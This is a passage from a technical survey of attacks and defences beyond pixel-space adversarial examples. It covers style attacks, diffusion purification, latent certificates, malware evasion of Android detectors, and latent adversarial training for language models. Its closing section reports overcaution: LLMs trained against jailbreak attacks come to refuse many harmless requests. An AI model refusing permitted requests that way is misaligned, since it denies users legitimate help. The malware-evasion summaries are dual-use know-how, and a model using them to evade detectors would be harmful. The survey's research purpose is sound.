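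These failures don't contradict the defences' claims, though, because the defences aimed at robustness within an ℓp ball and the style attack leaves that ball. On the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, PGD changed no value by more than about 0.03, while the largest change in each style example averaged 0.27. Even PixelDP's 0.0% is compatible with its mathematical guarantee, which covers only small pixel changes.

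The comparison with PGD is also uneven, because a pixel budget and a budget for channel statistics have no common unit. A larger ε would have made PGD more successful too. Human judgement allows a rough comparison, and users somewhat preferred PGD's images on the hardened ImageNet classifier. The results show that hardened classifiers had a serious weakness outside the ε-ball, but not that style changes are more dangerous than equally visible pixel noise.

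More recent tests show the same weakness, but its size depends heavily on the attack. In 2025, Fazlija and colleagues tried several attacks on a hardened ImageNet classifier; some rarely succeeded and one nearly always did. The Latent Transfer Attack of 2026 also outperformed the pixel-space attacks it was compared with on adversarially trained models, though it changed the pixels more.

### Cleaning the image first

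DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, requires no advance knowledge of the attack. It relies on the idea that an adversarial example lies off the data manifold, so denoising moves it back to a likely image and removes the perturbation. An attacker who builds the example with a generative model can evade the defence, because the example may already be a likely image.

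In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025), purification with DiffPure noticeably weakened MI-FGSM, a pixel-space attack, but the success rate of AdvDiff, which uses a diffusion model, rose. According to the paper, SD-NAE, another diffusion attack, may succeed partly because it changes what the picture shows in uncontrolled ways. A purifier cannot restore the original label after such a change, and should not, because the label no longer describes the picture.

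Results are similar in face recognition. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested DiffPure against two attacks that change attributes such as age, expression or pose. DiffPure helped against DiffPrivate, which uses a latent diffusion model, but made their own attack, BoundStyle, more effective. BoundStyle changes the latent code of the image generator StyleGAN3. They found that DiffPrivate adds faint pixel noise along with its visible edits. JPEG compression, which mostly removes fine detail, also made DiffPrivate much less successful. A purifier can therefore appear to stop a semantic attack when it has only removed the accompanying noise.

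### Training on one attack and testing on another

If pixel-space training doesn't cover style changes, a classifier can be trained on style examples. Xu and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained three hardened versions, each on one attack, then tested these and an ordinary classifier on four attacks. Apart from the accuracy column, the table gives attack success rates on 1,000 test images.

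| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Style | HSV | Semantic | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| On PGD examples | 78.1% | 94.0% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| On semantic examples | 76.9% | 95.7% | 69.9% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| On style examples | 82.4% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Training on the style attack helped against that attack. Although the training did not include the HSV attack, it helped there too, perhaps because both attacks change colours. It did little against PGD, and training on PGD left the style attack almost as successful as before.

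The paper contradicts itself about which other attacks PGD training helps against. The main text says that it helps against the semantic attack but not HSV, while the appendix says the opposite. The table supports the main text, since the semantic attack's success rate fell from 100% to 78.8% and HSV's rose slightly. HSV's rise may come from more errors on unperturbed images rather than greater vulnerability to the attack. PGD training increased those errors from 7.9% to 21.9%, and if the success rates include images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, this alone could raise them by more than three points.

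The conditions favoured PGD training over style training. Xu and colleagues trained against PGD with ε = 8/255 but tested with a weaker attack, at 4/255. Their style attack was stronger in testing than in training, using 2,000 search steps instead of 400. Style training also ran for 25 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the other methods. The drop from 100% to 73.3% therefore probably understates what style training could achieve.

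They also varied the number of attack steps and the network.

| Network | Attack steps in training | Passes through the data | Accuracy, unaltered | Style attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 100 | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 100 | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 200 | 25 | 81.9% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 400 | 25 | 82.4% | 73.3% |
| Wider ResNet-18 | 200 | 25 | 82.9% | 72.5% |
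| ResNet-28 | 200 | 25 | 84.5% | 66.4% |

Increasing the number of steps from 200 to 400 gained almost nothing, but the deeper network lowered the success rate by a further 7.3 points and was also more accurate on ordinary images. The table is harder to interpret because the number of passes changes along with the number of steps. If each pass attacks every image once, 50 steps over 100 passes and 200 steps over 25 passes both total 5,000 steps per image, and the stronger 200-step attack did almost ten points better.

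The computation required is a serious obstacle here. Mądry and colleagues needed seven attack steps per image in each pass, while a style attack with 200 steps also has to run the decoder and the encoder at every step.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, ran a larger cross-training experiment. They started from a CIFAR-10 classifier hardened against ℓ∞ changes, trained it further on one attack for three passes, and measured the change in its accuracy under each of the other attacks. Their semantic attacks include fog, snow, blur, wood grain and warping. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce ℓp robustness. The gains and losses over all pairs of attacks added up to slightly less than zero.

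This seems to conflict with the earlier table, where training on semantic examples made PGD much less successful, but both results may be right because the studies used different baseline classifiers and different attacks. Xu and colleagues compared their hardened networks with an ordinary classifier, which had almost no robustness to PGD to lose, whereas Wang and colleagues started with one that was already considerably robust to it.

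### Perceptual adversarial training

Instead of choosing one attack, a developer can choose a broader set of images. Perceptual adversarial training replaces the pixel ball with the images that lie within a small LPIPS distance d of the original:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L_M(x',\,y)\Big]$$

Faint noise, a slight recolouring and a small warp can all leave an image at a low LPIPS distance from the original, so one training set might protect a classifier against several attacks that the developer never listed.

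The inner search is harder than with a pixel ball. For a small pixel change η, the LPIPS distance is approximately ηᵀGη, where the matrix G describes how strongly the network's features respond to each pixel direction. With g for the gradient of the loss, the step that raises the loss most is

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{g^{\top}G^{-1}g}}\;G^{-1}g$$

if G has an inverse. Suppose an image has two pixels, the loss rises equally fast with both, and G has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With ε = 0.01, the best step is about (0.012, 0.194). The attacker moves the second pixel 16 times as far, because the features hardly react to it. Ordinary PGD with a sign step would move both by the same amount.

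For a 224 × 224 photograph, G would have about 22.7 billion entries, so an attack can only approximate this step. The method could also go wrong because the formula allows the largest changes in directions that the LPIPS network does not respond to, and people may notice those changes.

According to Shapira and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers on imperceptible changes and tested them only against other imperceptible changes and spatial ones. It is therefore unclear how well this training works against visible edits that preserve the label, such as a different hairstyle or a repainted car.

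### Training for several attacks

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses the term "unforeseen robustness" for protection against attacks the defender did not know about. Its own, more modest approach is to train the model further whenever a new attack appears, including attacks outside the ℓp ball. The developer then has to make sure each round doesn't undo the robustness gained in earlier ones.

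Wang and colleagues analyse why it might. Let R be the model's average loss under two attacks, and suppose further training on one of them moves the weights by Δθ. Write ψ for the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient of the loss under that one attack, and λ for the largest curvature of R. To second order, R changes by at most

$$-\|\nabla R\|_2\,\|\Delta\theta\|_2\cos\psi+\tfrac12\lambda\,\|\Delta\theta\|_2^2$$

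This is negative as long as

$$\|\Delta\theta\|_2<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R\|_2\cos\psi}{\lambda}$$

For example, if the gradient of R has length 1, the angle is 60° and the curvature is 10, the weights can safely move 0.1. At 90° the safe distance is zero. Training for too long on one attack can therefore increase the average loss even if the first steps reduce it.

The developer could avoid this by computing every attack at each training step, but with the 21 attacks that Wang and colleagues use, this takes about 21 times as many attack computations. Picking one attack at random is cheap, but the same attack may come up several times in a row and move the weights too far. Their method also uses one attack per step but chooses it more carefully, treating the attacks like slot machines with unknown payouts. An attack scores well if recent training on it has reduced its own loss and the losses of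 the others. It also gets a bonus of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_v}}$$

where N is the total number of choices so far and N_v is the number of times this attack came up. After 1,000 choices, the bonus is about 1.18 for an attack used 10 times and 0.37 for one used 100 times. The scores set probabilities, so even an attack with a low score still gets an occasional turn.

The 21 attacks include 17 semantic attacks, three ℓp attacks and a perceptual version of PGD. Wang and colleagues report that their method gives better overall robustness than earlier random-sampling methods. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with an 18-layer network, so it is unclear how well it would work for large photographs.

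### Training on changes to a latent code

Other developers train on examples that a decoder produces, as in Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold training and Wong and Kolter's training on learned perturbation sets. Shapira and colleagues apply the idea to face recognition, where a system extracts features from two photographs and accepts them as the same person if the features are similar enough. Their attacker tries to make a photograph x look unlike another photograph x_e of the same person:

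$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(h(f^{-1}(f(x)+\delta)),\,h(x_e)\big)$$

Here h is the feature extractor, including its usual cropping and alignment, and sim is the similarity of the features. The attack, BoundStyle, works as follows.

1. An encoder finds a StyleGAN3 code for the photograph, and gradient descent improves it.
2. A little extra training adjusts the generator to this face, so that the decoded copy is almost exact.
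3. The attacker starts from a random δ in the ball and computes the gradient.
4. The attacker divides the gradient by its largest entry and takes a step of size α against it.
5. If δ is now longer than ε, the attacker shrinks it to that length.

The last three steps repeat. Unlike PGD's sign step, dividing by the largest entry keeps the entries in proportion, so numbers that have little effect on the similarity change very little. BoundStyle is about 9.5 times faster than DiffPrivate, and a version with few steps is fast enough to use in training.

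The defence, StyleAT, trains the feature extractor on three versions of each face: the original, a BoundStyle edit, and that edit with PGD noise added. Each version has its own loss, which is lower when the network places the photograph closer to one of the same person than to one of the most similar stranger in the batch. The training set has 52,269 pairs of photographs, and the developers chose the number of attack steps so that training finishes within a few days.

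StyleAT raised accuracy under BoundStyle by up to 28.6% over undefended models, while defences not designed for semantic attacks gained at most 6.0%. Against DiffPrivate, which was not used in its training, the gain reached 46.3%. Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence works on unfamiliar semantic attacks. However, some of the gain may come from the PGD noise used in training, because DiffPrivate also relies partly on pixel noise. All these figures are the best over several settings, on test sets of 216 and 156 matching pairs.

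### A guarantee from noise in latent space

Surviving a set of attacks leaves open whether another would succeed. Randomized smoothing can prove that none would, with a small chance of error. The usual version adds noise to the pixels, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, add it to a latent code. They draw many codes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ centred on the original code z, decode each one, classify the images and take the most common label.

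Let p_A be the probability of the winning label A and p_B that of the runner-up B. An attacker now shifts z by a distance r. We know nothing about the shape of the region in which the classifier answers A, but the worst shape is a half-space that the shift moves directly away from. In that case, the probability of A falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. By the same argument, the probability of B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Label A therefore stays ahead as long as r is below

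$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.146. The proof treats the decoder and the classifier as one function and makes no assumptions about either, so it doesn't require a Lipschitz constant for the decoder.

Zhang and colleagues use this to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts nameable attributes, such as wing colour, and then uses them to choose the label. The table gives results for generated pictures of 200 bird species. "Kept label" is the share of pictures for which the smoothed classifier gives the same label that both models gave the unperturbed picture.

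| Noise σ | ResNet-50, kept label | ResNet-50, average radius | Concept model, kept label | Concept model, average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 0.023 | 97.4% | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 0.075 | 84.9% | 0.067 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 0.103 | 77.2% | 0.092 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 0.126 | 57.1% | 0.118 |

More noise gives a larger radius but loses more labels, and the concept model has no general advantage. The radii are also small. StyleGAN generators usually start from 512 standard normal numbers, so two random codes would be about 32 apart, and a radius of 0.1 would be about 0.3% of that distance.

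On RIVAL-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, both models kept every label and had an average radius of 0.246 at σ = 0.10. The test could certify a radius of at most about 0.25, because Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 noisy samples per picture, and even if all 1,000 give the same label, the true probability of that label might be slightly below 1. Both models are close to this limit, so the result is little evidence of which is more stable.

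They also certify changes to named concepts, using noise that flips each concept with probability ρ, for example from "has a red wing" to "does not". Take ρ = 0.1 and a label that wins 95% of the samples. The noise leaves any particular concept alone in 90% of samples and flips it in 10%. If an attacker flips that concept, these shares swap. In the worst case, the label had won all of the first group and half of the second, so it now wins 0.1 + 0.45 = 55%, which is still a majority. A label that started with 94% could drop to 46% and lose its majority. At this noise level, the certificates allow an average of about 1.8 flips on RIVAL-10 but practically none on the birds.

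### Images that the decoder cannot produce

A latent certificate covers exactly these images:

$$\{\, f^{-1}(z+\eta) : \|\eta\|_2\le R \,\}$$

An image outside the decoder's range is never in this set, however close it is to the original in pixels. For example, the earlier decoder turns a number b into the image (b, 0). Suppose M answers "cat" when x₁ + 10x₂ is above zero, and the starting code is 3, whose image is (3, 0). With σ = 1, the noisy code stays positive with probability Φ(3), or about 99.87%, so "cat" wins with a certified radius of 3. The certificate is correct, because every positive code gives an image that M labels "cat". But the image (3, −0.4) has a score of −1, so M gets it wrong after a pixel change of only 0.4. The certificate does not cover this image because no code produces it.

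With real generators, the excluded images include almost all images altered by pixel noise. Zhang and colleagues tested only generated pictures and say that their results do not replace pixel-space tests. For a real photograph, the defender would first need a code that decodes to it exactly, and such a code may not exist. As with the certified digit classifier, the guaranteed label is wrong if a shift within the radius turns one species into another.

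In the example, the defender could solve the problem by encoding every incoming image. The encoder maps (3, −0.4) to 3, which the smoothed classifier again labels "cat". This defence works for pixel changes in general if the defender knows how far those changes can move the embedding.

### Using an embedding to certify pixel changes

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use an encoder but no decoder. They start from an image encoder that its developers had already hardened, and train extra layers so that the embeddings of each class roughly follow a normal distribution. The classifier picks the class whose distribution best fits the embedding, taking into account the distribution's spread and how common the class is.

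The shape of these distributions determines how far an embedding can move without changing the predicted class. For example, if two equally common classes have the same spread and centres at 0 and 4 on a line, the boundary is at 2, so an embedding at 1 can safely move by up to 1. If the encoder stretches distances near this image by at most a factor of L = 5, no pixel change with an ℓ2 norm below 1/5 = 0.2 can change the predicted class. Unlike the latent-noise certificate, this guarantee covers every image in an ordinary pixel ball, whether or not a generator could produce it.

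Real embeddings only approximately follow normal distributions. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the fitted one is at most κ, the share of certified images falls by at most √(κ/2). A divergence of 0.02 could therefore lower the share by up to 10 percentage points. The embeddings passed a statistical test of normality for every class, but that doesn't bound the divergence.

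The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images certified at each ℓ2 radius, with the best of four earlier methods for comparison.

| Radius | Emmanouilidis and colleagues | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
| 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% |

On ImageNet, their method certified 45.7% of images at radius 1, while DensePure, which uses a diffusion model, certified 67.0%. But their method took 2.7 minutes per image, compared with 36 minutes for DensePure.

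The factor L is a weak point in the chain. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate it with CLEVER, which samples gradients near the image and extrapolates from them to estimate the largest. This estimate can be too low. If the true factor in the example were 10, the safe pixel distance would be 0.1, not the reported 0.2. The reported radii are therefore not strict guarantees, unlike those from randomized smoothing, which hold with a stated probability.

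Emmanouilidis and colleagues leave semantic attacks as an open problem. A solution is still far off, because the largest radius in their CIFAR-10 tests is 1.0, and the decoder of Xu and colleagues moves the average image further than that before the attacker changes anything.

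## What happens when perturbed features cannot be decoded?

Researchers use "feature space attack", or the similar term "latent space attack", for the encoder-decoder attack and for three practices that involve no decoder. The table compares all four.

| What the attacker or developer changes | Where the limit applies | Where a real input comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An embedding, before decoding it | The embedding | The decoder |
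| The list of features that describes a program | The features | Someone has to build a program with those features |
| Pixels, so as to move an embedding | The pixels | The changed image is already an input |
| Activations inside a running network | The activations | There may be none |

### From a program to its features

A malware detector usually classifies a program using a list of numbers that describes it. Many of these numbers are ones and zeros that record whether the program has some property, such as a certain permission. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the function that computes the list the feature mapping, which corresponds to the encoder f. If x is the program and g classifies the list, the detector is M(x) = g(f(x)).

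In malware research, a feature-space attack changes only the list of features. Let δ now be a change to the features and Ω the set of allowed changes. The attacker looks for a δ in Ω for which g(f(x) + δ) is "harmless". Such a δ is often easy to find, but the result is a list of numbers, not a program. Finding a program with the features f(x) + δ is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

The difficulty of turning perturbed features back into an input depends on the encoder f. If f has an inverse, the attacker can use that as the decoder. If f has no inverse but does have gradients, as with a neural network that takes pixels as input, the attacker can backpropagate to the input and change it directly. Neither method usually works for software. Many programs share the same features, some lists of features belong to no program at all, and a feature such as whether a program requests a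 permission can't change by a small amount. The attacker has to edit the program and see which features result.

### Four constraints and their side effects

Pierazzi and colleagues write T for the sequence of edits and require the edited program T(x) to meet four constraints:

- The edits must be available to the attacker, who may, for example, be able to add code but not remove it.
- The program must keep its semantics, meaning that it still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition uses a set of tests that both versions must pass.
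- The program must be plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive preprocessing that involves no machine learning, such as the removal of unused code.

For images, researchers usually let the ℓp ball stand in for both meaning and plausibility. Software has no such shortcut.

Meeting the constraints can change features that the attacker wanted to leave alone. A new function call, for instance, needs valid parameters and the libraries it depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, η:

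$$f(T(x)) = f(x) + \delta + \eta$$

Suppose a detector checks four features of an app, adds up the weights of those present and reports malware if the total is above zero. The attacker wants to add a map.

| Feature | Weight | Original app | What the attacker wants | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows a map | −2.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Requests the user's location | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
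| Includes a network library | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total score | | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

In feature space, adding the map alone would fool the detector. But a working map also needs the location and the network library. With these side effects, η = (0, 0, 1, 1), the detector still reports malware. The side effects have an ℓ2 length of 1.41, compared with 1 for the change the attacker wanted.

If another app already had the location request and the library, adding a map would have no side effects, and that app's score would fall by the full 2 points instead of 0.5. So η depends on the program as well as on δ. The side effects can also help the attacker, as they would in this example if the location request and the library had negative weights.

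### How this compares with the encoder-decoder definition

In Xu and colleagues' terms, the attacker aims for the embedding B = f(x) + δ but produces an object whose embedding is f(T(x)). The difference between the two is η, so side-effect features are the decoding error, listed feature by feature instead of measured as a single length. The decoder condition limits the average length of this error. Pierazzi and colleagues do not limit it and require only that the finished program meet the constraints and fool the detector.

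In Xu and colleagues' attack, the attacker chooses the encoder, and M may use information that the encoder discards. A malware detector, by contrast, uses only the features its developer chose, so if η is zero, its output must be exactly what the attacker calculated.

The edits T replace the decoder. Because they start from the original program rather than from its features alone, there is no reconstruction error, since making no edits leaves the program unchanged.

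The set A corresponds roughly to Ω. The wellness conditions include nothing like the constraints on the finished program. They allow an attacker to replace every picture with the same picture of a truck, which a requirement to preserve semantics would rule out.

Pierazzi and colleagues list η = 0 for ordinary attacks on images, which matches the zero decoding error of the pixel-space attack.

### A feature-space attack is necessary but not sufficient

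Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists. They argue by contradiction, but there is also a direct proof. Suppose the edits T meet all the constraints and fool the detector. Let

$$\delta' = f(T(x)) - f(x)$$

which includes any side effects. Then g(f(x) + δ′) is "harmless", because f(x) + δ′ is simply the feature list of the edited program. The change δ′ also lies in Ω, because Ω includes every feature change that a valid program could show. So δ′ is a successful feature-space attack.

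The proof fails if Ω is stricter than the constraints on real programs. One earlier Android study let the attacker change at most 20 features. Even if no such change fools a detector, a real program that differs in 60 features might fool it.

The converse is false. In the map example, the wanted change fools the detector, but no program in the example has exactly those features. Pierazzi and colleagues get a sufficient condition by also requiring that, for every δ in Ω, some valid edits produce exactly f(x) + δ. Attackers who can set each pixel independently meet this requirement. Edits for one successful δ would be enough for an attack to exist, but the theorem requires edits for every δ in Ω because the attacker may not know the edits for that particular δ.

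The necessary condition is useful to defenders because a detector that withstands every change in Ω also withstands every real program that meets the constraints. But Ω may contain many changes that no program can exhibit, so withstanding all of them may be more than real attacks require.

### What happened with real apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. They attacked DREBIN, a linear detector with yes-or-no features, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker knew everything about both detectors.

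Every malicious app that Pierazzi and colleagues' software managed to edit evaded the detector, and most edits took less than 100 seconds. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the software crashed. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to between 73.3% and 89.5%, depending on the detector and on how confidently the attacker wanted to fool it. The researchers attribute the crashes to bugs in a research tool, so a better tool would probably come closer to 100%. They designed the edits to preserve the malicious behaviour and checked that the apps installed and started, but could not test everything each app does.

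Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but the resulting apps had much the same overall statistics as those that evaded DREBIN, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. The number of changed features had therefore overstated the protection. Before any attack, Sec-SVM also caught fewer of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set than DREBIN did (4,108 compared with 5,330).

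Later papers raise doubts about how far such results extend. According to *CaFA* (2025), no known technique produces real adversarial objects across different domains, and feature-space attacks often break rules that real data obey. For example, a changed customer record might give an age that contradicts the date of birth. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that some malicious programs may have no working variant that evades a given detector. This possibility doesn't contradict the Android result, which concerns two particular detectors.

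The doubts are strongest for network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reviews research published since 2022. Outsiders normally can't see such a detector's output, so they can't tell whether a change has worked. A change to the traffic must also survive feature extraction and the processing that follows. In the paper's experiments, regularly retraining the detector made gradient-based attacks less effective, even without adversarial examples in the training data.

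Defenders face the inverse feature-mapping problem too. Adversarial training on feature lists is much faster than editing programs, but the resulting robustness may not carry over to real programs because of side effects. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) ignores side effects during training, so the training can include feature lists that may not match any real program. It also adds a second detector for unusual inputs. On one Android dataset, accuracy stayed above 83% under 27 attacks and fell by less than 2.2% when there was no attack. The defense did worse when the attacker could imitate several harmless programs and keep the best result.

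*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) instead proposes solving the problem in the feature mapping. An attacker can alter almost any feature of a program's file by adding useless material, so the paper uses a mapping designed with such attacks in mind, which has only 40 features compared with several thousand in a standard mapping. This is possible because the defender chooses the mapping f, unlike in Xu and colleagues' definition.

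### Changing pixels to move an embedding

An image encoder has gradients, so an attacker can aim at an embedding without a decoder. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, study this with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same embedding space, and with related encoders. The attacker chooses a text and changes the picture so that its embedding moves towards that of the text:

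$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; 0.4\, f(x+\delta)\cdot e_t \;-\; \lambda\, f(x+\delta)\cdot e_y$$

Here δ is again a pixel change, e_t is the embedding of the target text, and e_y is the embedding of the correct label. All embeddings have length 1. The weight λ is 0.5 while the model still gives the correct label and 0.1 afterwards.

If J is the encoder's Jacobian at the current image, the gradient of f(x + δ)·e_t with respect to the pixels is Jᵀe_t. The matrix Jᵀ maps a direction in embedding space to a direction in pixel space, which is all the attacker needs from a decoder. This mapping is accurate only for small steps, so the attack recomputes the gradient at each of its 20 steps. After each one, it projects the image back onto the pixel ball.

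For example, an encoder might map a two-pixel image to a one-number embedding, 3x₁ + x₂. The attacker wants to raise the embedding by 1 but may change each pixel by only 0.03. Both components of the gradient, (3, 1), are positive, so the attacker raises both pixels by 0.03, and the embedding rises by 0.12. An attacker with a decoder would instead set the embedding directly and accept the resulting pixel change.

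This is therefore a pixel-space attack with an unusual loss. D²B also changes pixels directly, but it limits the activations. The names of attacks can be misleading. For example, *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) uses "latent space attack" for a pixel change within an ℓ∞ ball that pushes an image's embedding away from its original position.

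Moving an image's embedding towards a text does not necessarily put the described object in the picture. Yang and Zhou tested this with a separate ResNet-50, measuring how much its score for the target rose compared with its scores for 16 random labels. For reference, pictures blended half and half with a real image of the target reached 5.37. With pixel changes of up to 4/255, the averages for six encoders were between 0.08 and 0.39. At 64/255, eight times the usual limit, the best hardened encoder reached 5.24. Ordinary CLIP reached only about 0.8, although its embeddings ended up closest to the target text.

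No encoder reached the reference level, but a repeat of the blending test gave 4.65, so the best results are too close to call. The result for ordinary CLIP is clearer. A large movement in its embedding is almost useless for predicting what another model will detect in the image.

In an earlier experiment that Yang and Zhou cite, an independent classifier recognised the target in none of the attacked images, but in 64% of the images generated from their embeddings. Decoding an embedding can therefore produce an image with a recognisable target even when the attacked image it came from has none.

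### Changing activations directly

A developer can also change a network's activations directly while it runs, without finding an input that would produce the changed activations. This is useful for training language models, because text is made of discrete units called tokens and can't be varied continuously the way activations can. Searching through real text for adversarial examples is also slow.

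Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied this kind of training to language models. They split the model into early layers f and later layers g and solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where δ is a change to the activations and y is the desired output. The changed activations go straight into the later layers. Some papers, including *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), call those later layers a decoder, but they produce the model's output and do not reconstruct an input.

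Casper and colleagues want to protect a model against failures for which developers have not yet found an input; they don't expect an attacker to change its activations directly. Training on perturbed activations can cover such failures because it does not need the input.

It also covers states that no input can produce. Suppose the early layers turn a number x into the pair (max(0, x), max(0, −x)). The input 1 gives (1, 0) and the input −1 gives (0, 1), but no input makes both numbers positive. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0) contains (1, 0.4), so the later layers must learn to handle that state too. Casper and colleagues clip each activation to the range seen in the current batch to keep training away from irrelevant states, but this would not exclude (1, 0.4) if the batch contained both 1 and −1.

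As with the feature lists of programs, if the later layers behave correctly throughout the ball, they also behave correctly for every real input whose activations fall inside it. The ball can also miss real inputs, because a thoroughly reworded request may have activations far from those of the original.

Training with too large a ball of allowed perturbations can make a model overcautious. For example, if a harmful request sets some activation to 1.0 and a harmless question on a similar subject sets it to 0.4, training the model to refuse anywhere within 0.7 of the harmful request also teaches it to refuse the harmless question.

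Training a model on perturbed features that cannot be decoded into text can still protect it against adversarial text. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then tested them on reviews with adversarial text added. The table shows the results of a gradient-based attack on models trained with and without latent adversarial training.

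| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Attack success without | Attack success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 95% | 97% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 95% | 99% | 10% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 96% | 97% | 14% |

The film-review classifier lost little accuracy, but it cannot refuse to answer, so this test does not show whether the training makes chat models refuse harmless requests. *MixAT* (2025) measured those refusals. For a published version of Llama3-8B with latent adversarial training, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked fell from 90% to 40%. However, the model also answered fewer harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, 63.6% instead of 98.0%. When the researchers repeated the training with the public code, the model answered 84.4% of the harmless requests, but at least one attack worked for 67.5% of the harmful ones.

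The artificial states are probably not the only cause of the refusals. Training another model, Zephyr-7B, on real adversarial text reduced the share of harmless requests it answered from 98.8% to 33.6%.
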